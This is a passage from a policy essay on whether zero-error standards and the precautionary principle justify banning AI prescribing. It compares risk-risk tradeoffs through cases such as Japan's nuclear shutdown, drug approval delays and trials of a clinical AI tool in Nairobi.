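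Their choice could let people living near the cleaned site stop worrying about it. That peace of mind has value, but to justify the choice it has to be worth an extra case of cancer every year at the other site.

A ban on AI prescribing has a similar appeal. It would reduce the harm from AI prescriptions to zero, but the total would still include harm from whatever prescriptions doctors wrote instead. That appeal is therefore poor evidence that a ban would reduce harm overall. This does not prove that people who support a ban are biased, since they may have other reasons.

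### When a zero rule makes sense

The D.C. Circuit, despite its reluctance, called the Delaney Clause for colors "at least a comprehensible policy choice". Color additives had little value. Delaney himself said they had none "except so-called eye appeal", and manufacturers had other dyes. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that nobody could tell officials how to set a safe dose, so they had no sound basis for exceptions. If the science improved, Congress could change the law.

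These reasons can be put in terms of expected losses. If approving a harmful dye is 100,000 times worse than losing a shade of lipstick, approval makes sense only if the chance that the dye is harmful is below about one in 100,000. If an agency can't distinguish one in 100,000 from one in 1,000, a zero rule that refuses every suspect dye will do about as well as a comparative standard, and it will save the cost of studying the dyes.

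A zero rule may also make sense when the people judging the risk cannot be trusted. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that under the EU's rules, developers of high-risk AI will by default certify their own systems. A company that profits from approval has an incentive to conclude that the remaining risk is negligible, and a rule without exceptions gives it less room to do so. Independent testing would address the same problem while still allowing good systems to be approved, so the argument for a zero rule is strongest where no competent independent tester exists.

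Small exceptions can also add up. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that a person would need exposure to more than 2,000 chemicals, each with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, to reach a hundredth of the risk from smoking. The judges meant this to be reassuring, but 2,000 such risks total about 1 in 500, or around 680,000 extra cases of cancer over the lifetimes of 340 million Americans. An agency that considers each chemical separately might approve all 2,000 without deciding that this total was acceptable. A limit on total exposure would address this more directly, but it would require the agency to track everything it had approved.

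All of this depends on the substitutes being safer as well as cheap. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the clause covered only cancer, so a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer could switch to one that was toxic in some other way and carried a one-in-10-million risk.

Some uses of AI meet these conditions. A hospital would lose almost nothing by forbidding staff to use a chatbot to calculate drug doses from a patient's weight, because an ordinary calculator does the arithmetic more reliably. A regulator could ban open-ended chatbots in toys for toddlers, who have plenty of other toys and cannot recognize bad advice. The argument is much harder to apply to prescribing and driving, because the main substitutes for AI are doctors and human drivers, who also cause serious harm, and the benefits of a safer system could be large.

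## What the precautionary principle requires

Gershenson appeals to the precautionary principle in arguing that AI should not prescribe drugs without human oversight. The principle is often summed up as "better safe than sorry", but it has more than 20 definitions, ranging from a warning against waiting for proof of harm to a demand for proof of safety. Few of them come close to a zero-error standard, which would ban any system that makes harmful errors. Those that do tend to rule out the alternatives to AI as well.

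### The Rio and Wingspread formulations

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what such rules are meant to prevent. Regulators disregarded the danger while the link to lung disease was unproven, and by the time scientists had established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

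The Rio Declaration rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Suppose the same principle applied to medicine, and early reports suggested that an AI prescribing tool misses dangerous drug interactions, but nobody had run a controlled trial. The developer could not defeat a proposed safeguard just by pointing out that there had been no trial. The authorities would still have to choose a cost-effective safeguard, which might be a warning, a doctor's review or a ban.

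In 1998, a group of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists agreed on a stronger version at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reproduces their statement. The main differences are:

| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Threats covered | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
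| Effect of uncertainty | No excuse for postponing precautions | People should take precautions anyway |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | No mention |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On the proponent of the activity |
| Alternatives | No mention | Decision-makers must examine all of them, including no action |

Wingspread is closer to premise 3, because it calls for precautions against any threat of harm. But the precaution doesn't have to be a ban, and Wingspread also requires a comparison of alternatives, which a zero-error standard leaves out.

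Both versions also address unproven harm, while the argument for a ban starts from errors that are certain to happen. Once researchers have measured how often a prescribing tool injures patients, the remaining question is whether that rate is acceptable, which a rule against waiting for certainty doesn't answer.

### The burden of proof

The Science and Environmental Health Network, which helped convene the Wingspread meeting, explained that people responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". If that meant proving that the activity will never hurt anyone, no drug could meet this standard, and neither could any AI system that prescribes drugs.

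The network's own fact sheet is less demanding. Carolyn Raffensperger, in *The Precautionary Principle*, writes that proponents would have to show that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative was available. She describes drug approval as one of the more precautionary parts of existing law, because manufacturers must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Manufacturers must also disclose side effects, and she writes that "hazards are a part of life", so "safe" here can't mean free of risk.

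According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversing the burden of proof means that the authorities allow an activity only once its proponents produce a certain amount of evidence of safety, rather than allowing it until opponents produce a certain amount of evidence of harm. The encyclopedia calls it a common misconception that proponents must prove safety with absolute certainty.

For example, a regulator might demand 95% confidence that a tool seriously harms fewer than one patient in 1,000. About 3,000 prescriptions without a serious injury would meet that standard. A limit of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000, and no number of prescriptions would prove that the risk is zero.

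Even a modest threshold changes who does the research, because a company that has to show its product is safe before selling it has a reason to pay for trials. If the company can sell the product until somebody proves it harmful, it may prefer not to look for harm.

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, objects that the burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim, whatever the claim is. Many people already believe that genetically modified food is safe, he says, and reversing the burden would require them to change their minds without being given a reason. This is a good objection to a rule about what to believe, but it has less force against a rule about approval, because a regulator can withhold approval from a drug without believing it is dangerous.

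Some advocates do ask for certainty. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, testified to a U.S. Senate committee about cloning and genetic modification. He said that when an activity risks significant harm and scientists are uncertain about that risk, it should not go ahead "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) calls this the "super-strong" version in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. He points out that, read literally, it requires 100% certainty, which is more than criminal courts require to convict someone. It would exclude any AI system that might do significant harm, so it is close to a zero-error standard.

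### Evidence, threat and remedy

Most versions of the principle have the same three parts. The economist Alan Randall expresses them as a formula with three blanks: if the evidence is stronger than E that an activity poses a threat more serious than T, use a remedy more potent than R. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the parts the knowledge condition, the harm condition and the recommended precaution. Different ways of filling in the blanks produce very different rules for an AI prescribing tool:

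| Knowledge condition | Harm condition | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible that… | …the tool will kill a patient | Ban the tool |
| There is some scientific evidence that… | …the tool misses dangerous drug interactions | Have a doctor approve every prescription |
| Trials show that… | …the tool injures more patients than doctors do | Withdraw the tool until its developer fixes it |

All three rules are precautionary in form, so appealing to "the precautionary principle" doesn't settle which one to adopt. Someone who wants the rule in the top row has to explain why a mere possibility is enough evidence, why one death is enough harm and why only a ban is an adequate response.

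On the first point, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster finds that scholars of the principle seem to agree that the harm must be a realistic possibility and not a "far-fetched fantasy". Fatal prescribing errors easily meet that condition.

The harm condition is often vague. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* criticizes him for relying on words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" without making them clear. In medicine, "irreversible" hardly narrows the condition. Aspirin occasionally causes fatal bleeding, so a rule against anything that might do irreversible harm would ban it.

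Randall also thinks a good remedy should both protect against the threat and produce evidence about it. The more we are likely to learn from a remedy, the less evidence of danger we need before using it. Requiring doctors to review a tool's prescriptions and record its mistakes would do both, so fairly weak evidence of danger could justify it. A ban would protect patients from the tool's errors, but doctors would learn nothing more about how often it makes them.

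### Peterson's strike-out rule

Peterson formulated the version closest to a zero-error standard in 2003, before he wrote the article criticizing the principle. Decision-makers first set a limit on how bad an outcome may be, then reject every option that has a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than that limit. The rule gives no method for choosing among the remaining options.

Like a zero-error standard, Peterson's rule applies no matter how small a probability is, but it covers every option, not only the AI system.

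Suppose that c is set so that any patient's death counts as too bad. There are four options:

- The AI tool prescribes alone. It will sometimes recommend a fatal dose, so this option goes.
- Doctors review the tool's prescriptions. They will sometimes miss a fatal dose, so this option goes too.
- Doctors prescribe without the tool. They also make fatal errors.
- Nobody prescribes anything. Patients die of infections and heart disease that drugs could have treated.

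The precautionary principle rules out refusing the tool as well as using it, which leaves no option. A zero-error standard avoids this result only because the people who apply it never consider whether refusal could kill someone.

If we chose a limit that only a much worse outcome would cross, such as a million deaths, all four options would probably stay on the list, and the rule would give no guidance about prescribing. Rules that concentrate on the worst outcome, including maximin, are more plausible when only some of the options could end in catastrophe.

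Peterson's 2007 article opens with a drug trial in London the year before, in which six healthy volunteers became critically ill after taking the antibody TGN1412. He argues that the precautionary principle would prohibit most clinical trials, because researchers can't discover every adverse reaction without testing drugs on people. In his view, the sensible precaution was to give the drug to one volunteer at a time, which would have limited the damage without stopping the research.

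He also argues formally that the precautionary principle is incoherent. One of his conditions, Precaution, requires preferring the act that is less likely to be fatal. He means this condition to be weak enough for every supporter of the principle to accept, but he argues that it conflicts with three standard principles of rational choice. According to one of them, Archimedes, a small enough reduction in the risk of death can exactly balance an increase in the risk of a lesser harm.

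Two drugs illustrate the conflict between Archimedes and Precaution. Drug X sometimes causes headaches and occasionally kills. Drug Y causes fever in some patients who would only have had a headache on X, but it kills slightly fewer people. Archimedes implies that X and Y are equally good at some difference in death rates, while Precaution implies that Y is better however small the difference.

Peterson concludes that we should give up Precaution. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Thomas Boyer-Kassem replies that Peterson's argument fails and disputes three of its premises. But even if we keep Precaution, it doesn't support a zero-error standard. It compares options, so if an AI tool were less likely than a doctor to kill a patient, Precaution would favor the tool.

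### Sunstein's paralysis objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weak versions such as Rio, to which he thinks "no reasonable person could object". His target is a strong version, and he argues that it forbids every course of action. The objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that creates a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and avoiding the risk is expensive.
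2. Allowing a new technology often creates a possible risk of this kind.
3. Restricting the technology often creates one too.
4. A restriction is itself a step, so the principle applies to it.
5. In such cases, the principle forbids both allowing the technology and restricting it.

For Sunstein, a possible risk must meet a low threshold of scientific plausibility, so not every wild fear counts.

He gives three ways a restriction can be dangerous. It can deprive people of benefits, as when slow approval keeps a useful drug from patients. It can lead people to use a dangerous substitute, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. And it can cost so much that people become poorer, which may damage their health. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million, although researchers dispute whether the effect exists.

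One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the old limit of 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year. A proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. On the estimates above, spending that much could itself lead to four to about 30 deaths. The strong principle therefore rules out both limits. Choosing between them requires estimating how likely and how large each harm is.

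The same applies to a ban on AI prescribing, because some patients might get their medicine late or receive a worse prescription from a doctor. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* similarly argues that refusing an energy technology can also do major harm, so the main question is which choice is really the precautionary one.

Randall, who defends the principle, argues that Sunstein is attacking a version few people hold. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, Randall says, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This is a fair defense of the principle in general, but it doesn't help someone who wants to ban AI prescribing because it might kill a patient. That person does hold a version that applies whenever a single death is possible.

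Another reply is to ignore risks for which the evidence is too weak. Steel rejects this as a complete solution because there may also be enough evidence that a precaution causes harm. For example, a hospital that rejects an AI as a precaution continues to rely on doctors, and hospitals have plenty of evidence that doctors make fatal mistakes.

Steel argues that a government acts when it issues a regulation, so deaths caused by a ban would be harm the government had done, and preventing deaths from the tool would be the good it was trying to do. Steel makes this argument in reply to the objection that approving a dangerous tool is worse than keeping out a helpful one, because causing harm seems worse than failing to prevent it.

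### Steel's test and a ban on AI

Steel's own reply is that a precaution has to be in proportion to the threat, which he defines by two requirements:

- **Consistency.** The version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, decision-makers should prefer the less costly.

Steel uses climate change as an example. It could severely harm many millions of people, which he counts as a catastrophe. A carbon tax large enough to help might reduce the world's economic output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050, but he doesn't count that loss as a catastrophe. A rule against risking catastrophe can therefore recommend the tax without also forbidding it. The Notre Dame review asks how to compare an economic catastrophe with a health catastrophe, and Steel's test depends on the answer.

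For AI prescribing, the comparison is easier because both sides involve injuries to patients. The rule "If it is possible that a way of prescribing will kill a patient, stop using it" would ban the AI tool and leave prescribing to doctors. But doctors' prescriptions can also kill patients, so the rule would prohibit those too, and the ban fails the consistency test.

A defender could reword the rule as "If it is possible that an AI system will kill a patient, ban it." A ban can't cause a death by AI, so it now passes, but only because the rule leaves out other deaths the ban could cause. Steel criticizes a similar move by the philosopher Per Sandin, who suggested that prescribing antibiotics before surgery is a precaution only against infection, so the danger of breeding resistant bacteria doesn't count against it. Steel sees no justification for ignoring plausible and significant harm from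 a precaution.

Banning the tool also satisfies the rule "If there is good evidence that a way of prescribing kills more patients than doctors do now, stop using it," because doctors would go on prescribing as they do now. But this rule is a comparative standard, so it never requires banning a tool that is as safe as doctors.

Efficiency then limits what regulators can do about a tool that is less safe. Take these invented figures, with a target of no more deaths than doctors now cause:

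| Option | Deaths per 10 million prescriptions | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool prescribes alone | 15 | No |
| Doctors review the tool's prescriptions | 8 | Yes |
| Ban on the tool: doctors prescribe alone | 10 | Yes |

Review and a ban would both meet the target, so regulators should choose the less burdensome one. That could be the ban if review took doctors more time than writing the prescriptions themselves. A ban would also be the right choice if reviewers missed so many errors that review no longer met the target. If the tool alone caused only five deaths, the rule would not require any precaution.

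The Notre Dame review also warns that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times, because he wants precaution to influence both how scientists assess a risk and how regulators respond to it. Suppose a tool injures one patient in 10,000. If cautious researchers report one in 1,000 and regulators add another tenfold safety margin, the tool will look 100 times as dangerous as it is. If nobody adjusts the figures for doctors in the same way, a tool that is ten times safer than a doctor will appear ten times more dangerous.

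### The European Commission's guidelines

*Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how the European Commission intended to use the principle. Under this guidance, which doesn't change the law, precautionary measures "must not aim at zero risk, something which rarely exists".

Before officials invoke the precautionary principle, they need to have identified a possible harm and obtained a scientific evaluation that does not establish the size of the risk with enough certainty. Any measure they take should be proportionate to their chosen level of protection and consistent with what they have done in similar cases. They should also compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops.

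The Commission says that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others. But officials should, in its view, consider less restrictive measures that give the same protection, such as tighter controls or reduced exposure. On this approach, regulators could not ban AI prescribing just because it carries some risk. They would first have to find out whether supervising it or limiting which drugs it can prescribe would protect patients as well as a ban would.

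The guidelines also give public health more weight than economic considerations. This would count against a company that wanted approval because a delay would reduce its profits. It wouldn't settle whether to approve a tool that would injure some patients and save others, because patients' health is at stake either way.

The Commission notes that European law already puts the burden of proof on the makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives, who need approval before they can sell their products. For other products, it wants officials to decide case by case. An AI system that prescribes drugs clearly resembles the products on that list, so there is a good argument for requiring its developer to provide evidence of safety before deployment. The developer would not have to show that the risk was zero.

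### Precaution and innovation

Opponents of strict AI rules sometimes appeal to the "innovation principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle. Industry groups in Europe have promoted it since 2013. In their wording, whenever EU institutions consider new rules, "the impact on innovation should be fully assessed and addressed". Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require regulators to consider the harm from mistaken refusals as well as from mistaken approvals.

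He shows this with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how to make decisions from imperfect evidence. As before, q is the probability that a system is worse than its alternatives (here, before any tests), and A and R are the losses from a mistaken approval and a mistaken refusal. After a test, the regulator should refuse the system if

(probability of the result if the system is worse) / (probability of the result if it is better) > (1 − q)R / qA

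Suppose q is 50% and a mistaken approval is nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal. The right-hand side is then 1/9, so the regulator should approve the system only if the test result is at least nine times as likely to come from a better system as from a worse one.

There are three kinds of case:

- **Red light.** A mistaken approval would be so much worse that practically no result from the available tests could justify approval. The regulator should intervene now, as the weak precautionary principle recommends.
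- **Green light.** A mistaken refusal would be so much worse that practically no result could justify refusal. The regulator should allow the system now, as the weak innovation principle recommends.
- **Amber light.** The evidence could still change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

The amber zone disappears if the tests can't distinguish good systems from bad ones. Even a slight difference between the expected losses then decides the matter. Kaivanto thinks the same happens when people stop trusting scientists. Those more worried about harm from AI will want to shut it down, and those more worried about losing its benefits will want no restrictions.

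The strong forms of the two principles are incompatible. Kaivanto traces them to values that people refuse to trade off against anything else, which amounts to making A or R infinite. If A is infinite, the right-hand side of the formula is zero, and no test result could justify approving a system that has any chance of being worse. If R is infinite, no test result could justify refusing such a system. He describes a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, as the mirror image of the super-strong precautionary principle, because it argues that "speculative concerns" should not hold back AI's "concrete benefits".

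The formula's result is only as reliable as its inputs, and Kaivanto expects rival interest groups to dispute all of them. The formula also requires a list of what could go wrong under each decision. Regulators can draw up a reasonable list for a tool that renews prescriptions, but Kaivanto doubts that anyone can do so for a general-purpose model, because its possible uses, including malicious ones, are open-ended.

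## Risk-risk tradeoffs and the harm of not using a system

Risk-risk analysis also starts by listing what could go wrong under each decision. It addresses the problem Sunstein describes, that a measure against one risk can create or increase another. The policy analyst John Graham and the lawyer Jonathan Wiener gave the method its fullest treatment in *Risk versus Risk* (1995).

### Target risks and countervailing risks

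In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Name the target risk, which is the reason for the measure.
2. Find the countervailing risks, which the measure would create or increase.
3. Compare the risks by their probability, their severity, who bears them and how certain the evidence is.
4. Look for an option that reduces the target risk without adding so much to the others.

Airbags show why the comparison involves more than adding up deaths. In 1997 the U.S. road safety agency reported that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds saved more people than they killed, but passenger-side airbags saved only about five people for each child they killed, compared with nearly 80 per death on the driver's side. Putting children in the back seat removes most of the danger to them while adults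 in the front keep their protection.

Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether the harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Suppose the target risk is that an AI tool will prescribe the wrong drug to patients on one hospital ward. Each type could arise as follows:

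- **Offset.** The hospital bans the tool, and the same patients get wrong prescriptions from tired doctors.
- **Substitution.** The hospital bans the tool, and the patients wait weeks for any prescription at all. Some have strokes because nobody treated their blood pressure.
- **Transfer.** The hospital keeps the tool but moves two doctors from another ward to check its work. Patients on the other ward get more wrong prescriptions from the doctors who are left.
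- **Transformation.** The hospital takes the two doctors from the emergency department instead, and people with heart attacks wait longer for treatment.

An offset is the easiest type to judge, because the same patients face the same kind of harm and the analyst only has to count cases. For a substitution, the analyst must judge how many rashes are as bad as one stroke. A transfer can lower total harm and still be unfair to the patients on the other ward, who did not benefit from the tool.

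### When the best option is a worse system

Imagine a health service with 10,000 people who need care. Clinicians see 6,000 of them and seriously harm 5%, or 300. The other 4,000 see nobody, and 10% of them, or 400, come to serious harm. An AI system would seriously harm 6% of the people who used it. The service has three options:

| Option | Harmed among the 6,000 | Harmed among the 4,000 | Total |
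|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the AI | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| AI for everyone | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| AI for the unseen only | 300 | 240 | 540 |

The best option is to give the AI system only to the patients whom clinicians don't see, even though it is worse than the clinicians. A regulator who compared it only with clinicians would refuse it, and 160 more people would come to harm as a result. Giving the system to everyone would also be better than a ban, but it involves a risk transfer, because 60 more of the clinicians' patients would come to harm while 160 fewer of the unseen patients would.

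All this depends on the AI's rate of harm. If the rate is *a*, a ban leaves 700 people harmed, AI for everyone leaves 10,000*a*, and AI for the unseen only leaves 300 + 4,000*a*. The best option therefore changes as follows:

| AI's rate of serious harm | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | AI for everyone |
| Between 5% and 10% | AI for the unseen only |
| Above 10% | Ban |

Above 10%, the unseen patients would be better off with no care than with the AI.

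The example also assumes that only the unseen patients use the AI. Suppose its rate of harm is 8%. Giving it only to the unseen then leaves 620 people harmed in total, but each patient who switches from a clinician to the AI, perhaps because it is cheaper or has no queue, faces a risk 3 percentage points higher. If more than about 2,670 of the 6,000 switched, a ban would have been better. At a 6% rate of harm, even if all 6,000 switched, the total harmed would be 600, which is fewer than under a ban.

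In a real health service, the 10% would be the hardest of these figures to find, because hospitals keep records of the patients they treat and know much less about the people they never see.

### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Some of the best evidence that a precaution can kill people comes from Japan, which shut down all its nuclear reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and household electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

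Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, studied monthly records from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Regions had depended on nuclear power to different degrees, so prices rose by different amounts and at different times. This let the researchers separate the effect of prices from that of a cold winter or a national recession. Their argument has three steps:

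1. When prices rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity. Most Japanese homes outside the north rely on electricity for heating.
2. More people died in cold weather. One extra day below freezing raised mortality by about 0.7%.
3. Freezing weather killed more people when electricity cost more.

They estimate that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014, almost a fifth of all deaths from freezing weather. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the national total would be over 4,500.

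The researchers cite projections of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation. The 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than these two figures combined, so the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on the national figure. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier draft of the paper, said that the decision to stop nuclear production "caused more harm than good", but that phrase does not appear in the introduction or conclusion of the published version.

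The accident's death toll is also the wrong figure to compare, because closing the other reactors could only prevent a future accident. By the national estimate, the shutdown caused about 1,100 deaths a year. For it to prevent as many deaths as it caused, another accident on the scale of Fukushima would have had to happen about every 15 months without it, which is far more often than anyone expected. But a future accident might have been much worse, and the comparison leaves out the contaminated land and the people who lost their homes. It also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would count against the shutdown.

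The estimate may also be too high, because it appears to attribute the whole price rise to the shutdown. Prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and oil was expensive in those years.

The government also asked people to save electricity, setting summer reduction targets of up to 15% for some regions. It advised households to use fans where possible and to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions with higher and lower targets and found that hot days killed more people where the targets were higher. It attributed nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year to the energy saving. In its analysis, higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, which may be why Neidell and colleagues found no effect of prices on deaths from heat.

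Many of these deaths might have been avoidable without restarting any reactors, for example if the government had told old people to keep their air conditioners on. The harm of refusing a technology depends partly on how well people prepare to do without it.

Japan also took away something people already relied on. The closest parallel in AI is withdrawing a tool from a clinic that has used it for years and no longer hires staff to do that work. Refusing a new tool leaves people no worse off than before, though they might have been better off with it.

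### Delayed drugs

Drug regulators have faced this problem for much longer. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey rightly kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere. Congress responded to the disaster in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law did more harm than good. He found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and estimated that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But new drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which had not passed the same law, so the law probably caused only part of the fall.

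From 1992, by contrast, the FDA charged drug companies fees and used the money to review their applications faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients and companies gained the equivalent of well over 100,000 years of life from earlier access. They estimated that the loss from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn was at most about 56,000 years. The first figure, however, is a conversion from money, not a count of patients who lived longer. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, which suggests that hurrying reviews can also cause harm.

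The Mercatus Center, a research institute that tends to favor lighter regulation, argues that the FDA gives more weight to losses than to gains and that patients wait too long for beneficial drugs as a result. Delay clearly harms patients when a drug works. But researchers usually calculate that harm for drugs already known to work, and a regulator doesn't know in advance which drugs those will be. A fair estimate of the harm from delaying drugs or AI systems for testing also has to account for the bad ones that testing kept out.

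### An AI tool in Nairobi's clinics

Evidence about refusing medical AI is more limited, but some comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a possible danger. The clinician makes all the decisions. Reviewers of an earlier version found both harmful advice and cases where a risk disappeared after the clinician used the tool.

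In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to the two groups. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, 108 physicians rated the notes without being told which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. At that rate, if Penda refused the tool, about 29,000 more of its 400,000 visits a year would involve a treatment error.

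These were errors in the notes, and many would not have harmed anyone. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

The tool also had a possible countervailing risk. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with it and 13 minutes without it. In a full clinic, longer visits could mean that some people don't get seen, which would be a transfer or transformation of risk from the patients in the room to those in the queue.

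Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed this with a randomized trial of what happened to patients. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, a missed diagnosis, an emergency visit or death. The results, published in 2026, were:

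| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no benefit. Independent physicians judged diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 42 as at least somewhat unsafe, so the tool would fail a zero-error standard. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the 1,000 cases, which may have limited its effects.

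The trial was too small to show whether the tool reduces treatment failures. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The researchers' best estimate is that the tool prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. If the same figures held for all 400,000 of Penda's annual visits, refusing the tool would lead to about 2,000 extra failures a year, but the true figure could be anywhere from 5,200 extra to 400 fewer.

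So there is good evidence that refusing this tool would lead to worse notes and treatment plans, but only weak evidence that refusing it would make patients sicker. Neither study provides evidence about people who see no clinician, like the 4,000 in the invented example. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had reached the health system. The other 40% occur among people who had not, and a tool that only helps clinicians can do little for them. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI may have its biggest impact by widening access to care.

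### The side-benefits of saying no

The legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, object that this kind of analysis is biased against regulation because it looks for harms a regulation might accidentally cause and ignores accidental benefits. For example, the United States tightened its limit on carbon monoxide from cars to make the air cleaner, but the change also reduced deaths from carbon monoxide in accidents and suicides.

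They thought that institutions made this bias worse. In their view, the White House office that reviews regulations gave more weight to side-harms than to side-benefits. Graham had become head of that office in 2001.

Rascoff and Revesz make a good objection to risk-risk analyses that count a regulation's side-harms but leave out its side-benefits. They would keep the method and count both. A ban on medical AI, for example, could have several side-benefits. Clinicians might keep skills that they would lose by relying on a machine, and the health service might spend the money it saves on more staff.

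In the invented example, seeing a clinician cuts an unseen patient's risk from 10% to 5%. If a ban led the service to hire enough clinicians to see 1,000 of the 4,000 unseen patients, the number harmed would fall from 700 to 650. To match the 540 harmed under the best AI option, the new clinicians would have to see 3,200 of them. A supporter of the ban could argue that this would happen, but would need to say who would pay for the clinicians and how long it would take to train them.

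### Benefits that nobody has seen yet

A more practical objection is that forgone benefits are speculative, and that the people who estimate them often have something to sell. OpenAI funded the study by Korom and colleagues, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and OpenAI had no part in designing or analyzing it, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. The first study reported clear benefits, but the more independent trial did not find a significant benefit for patients. The two studies measured different things, so this difference doesn't show that anyone distorted the results. But someone who read only the first would probably have expected too much benefit.

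When a seller claims a benefit that nobody has proved, regulators can ask how wrong the seller would have to be for the system not to be worth offering. This is better than ignoring the benefit, because treating it as zero is also a guess, and usually a poor one. If a company says that its system harms 6% of patients, and 10% of patients whom nobody sees come to harm, then offering those patients the system is worthwhile unless its true rate of harm is at least 10%, which is two-thirds higher than the company says. If independent testers can't rule out an error that large, the regulator has a good reason to wait for a trial.

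### Where the analysis stops

It is hard to say when an analyst has followed a decision's effects far enough, because each effect has further effects. Neidell and colleagues linked Japan's nuclear shutdown to winter deaths through higher electricity prices. A study by He and Tanaka linked it to summer deaths through energy-saving campaigns, and estimated a much higher death toll. Someone else could add air pollution, or the effect of expensive electricity on jobs. The Center for Progressive Reform, a network of American scholars who favor strong regulation, describes risk-risk analysis as closely allied with cost-benefit analysis, which it sees as an attempt at "comprehensive rationality". No regulator can achieve that, and trying to could delay regulation indefinitely.

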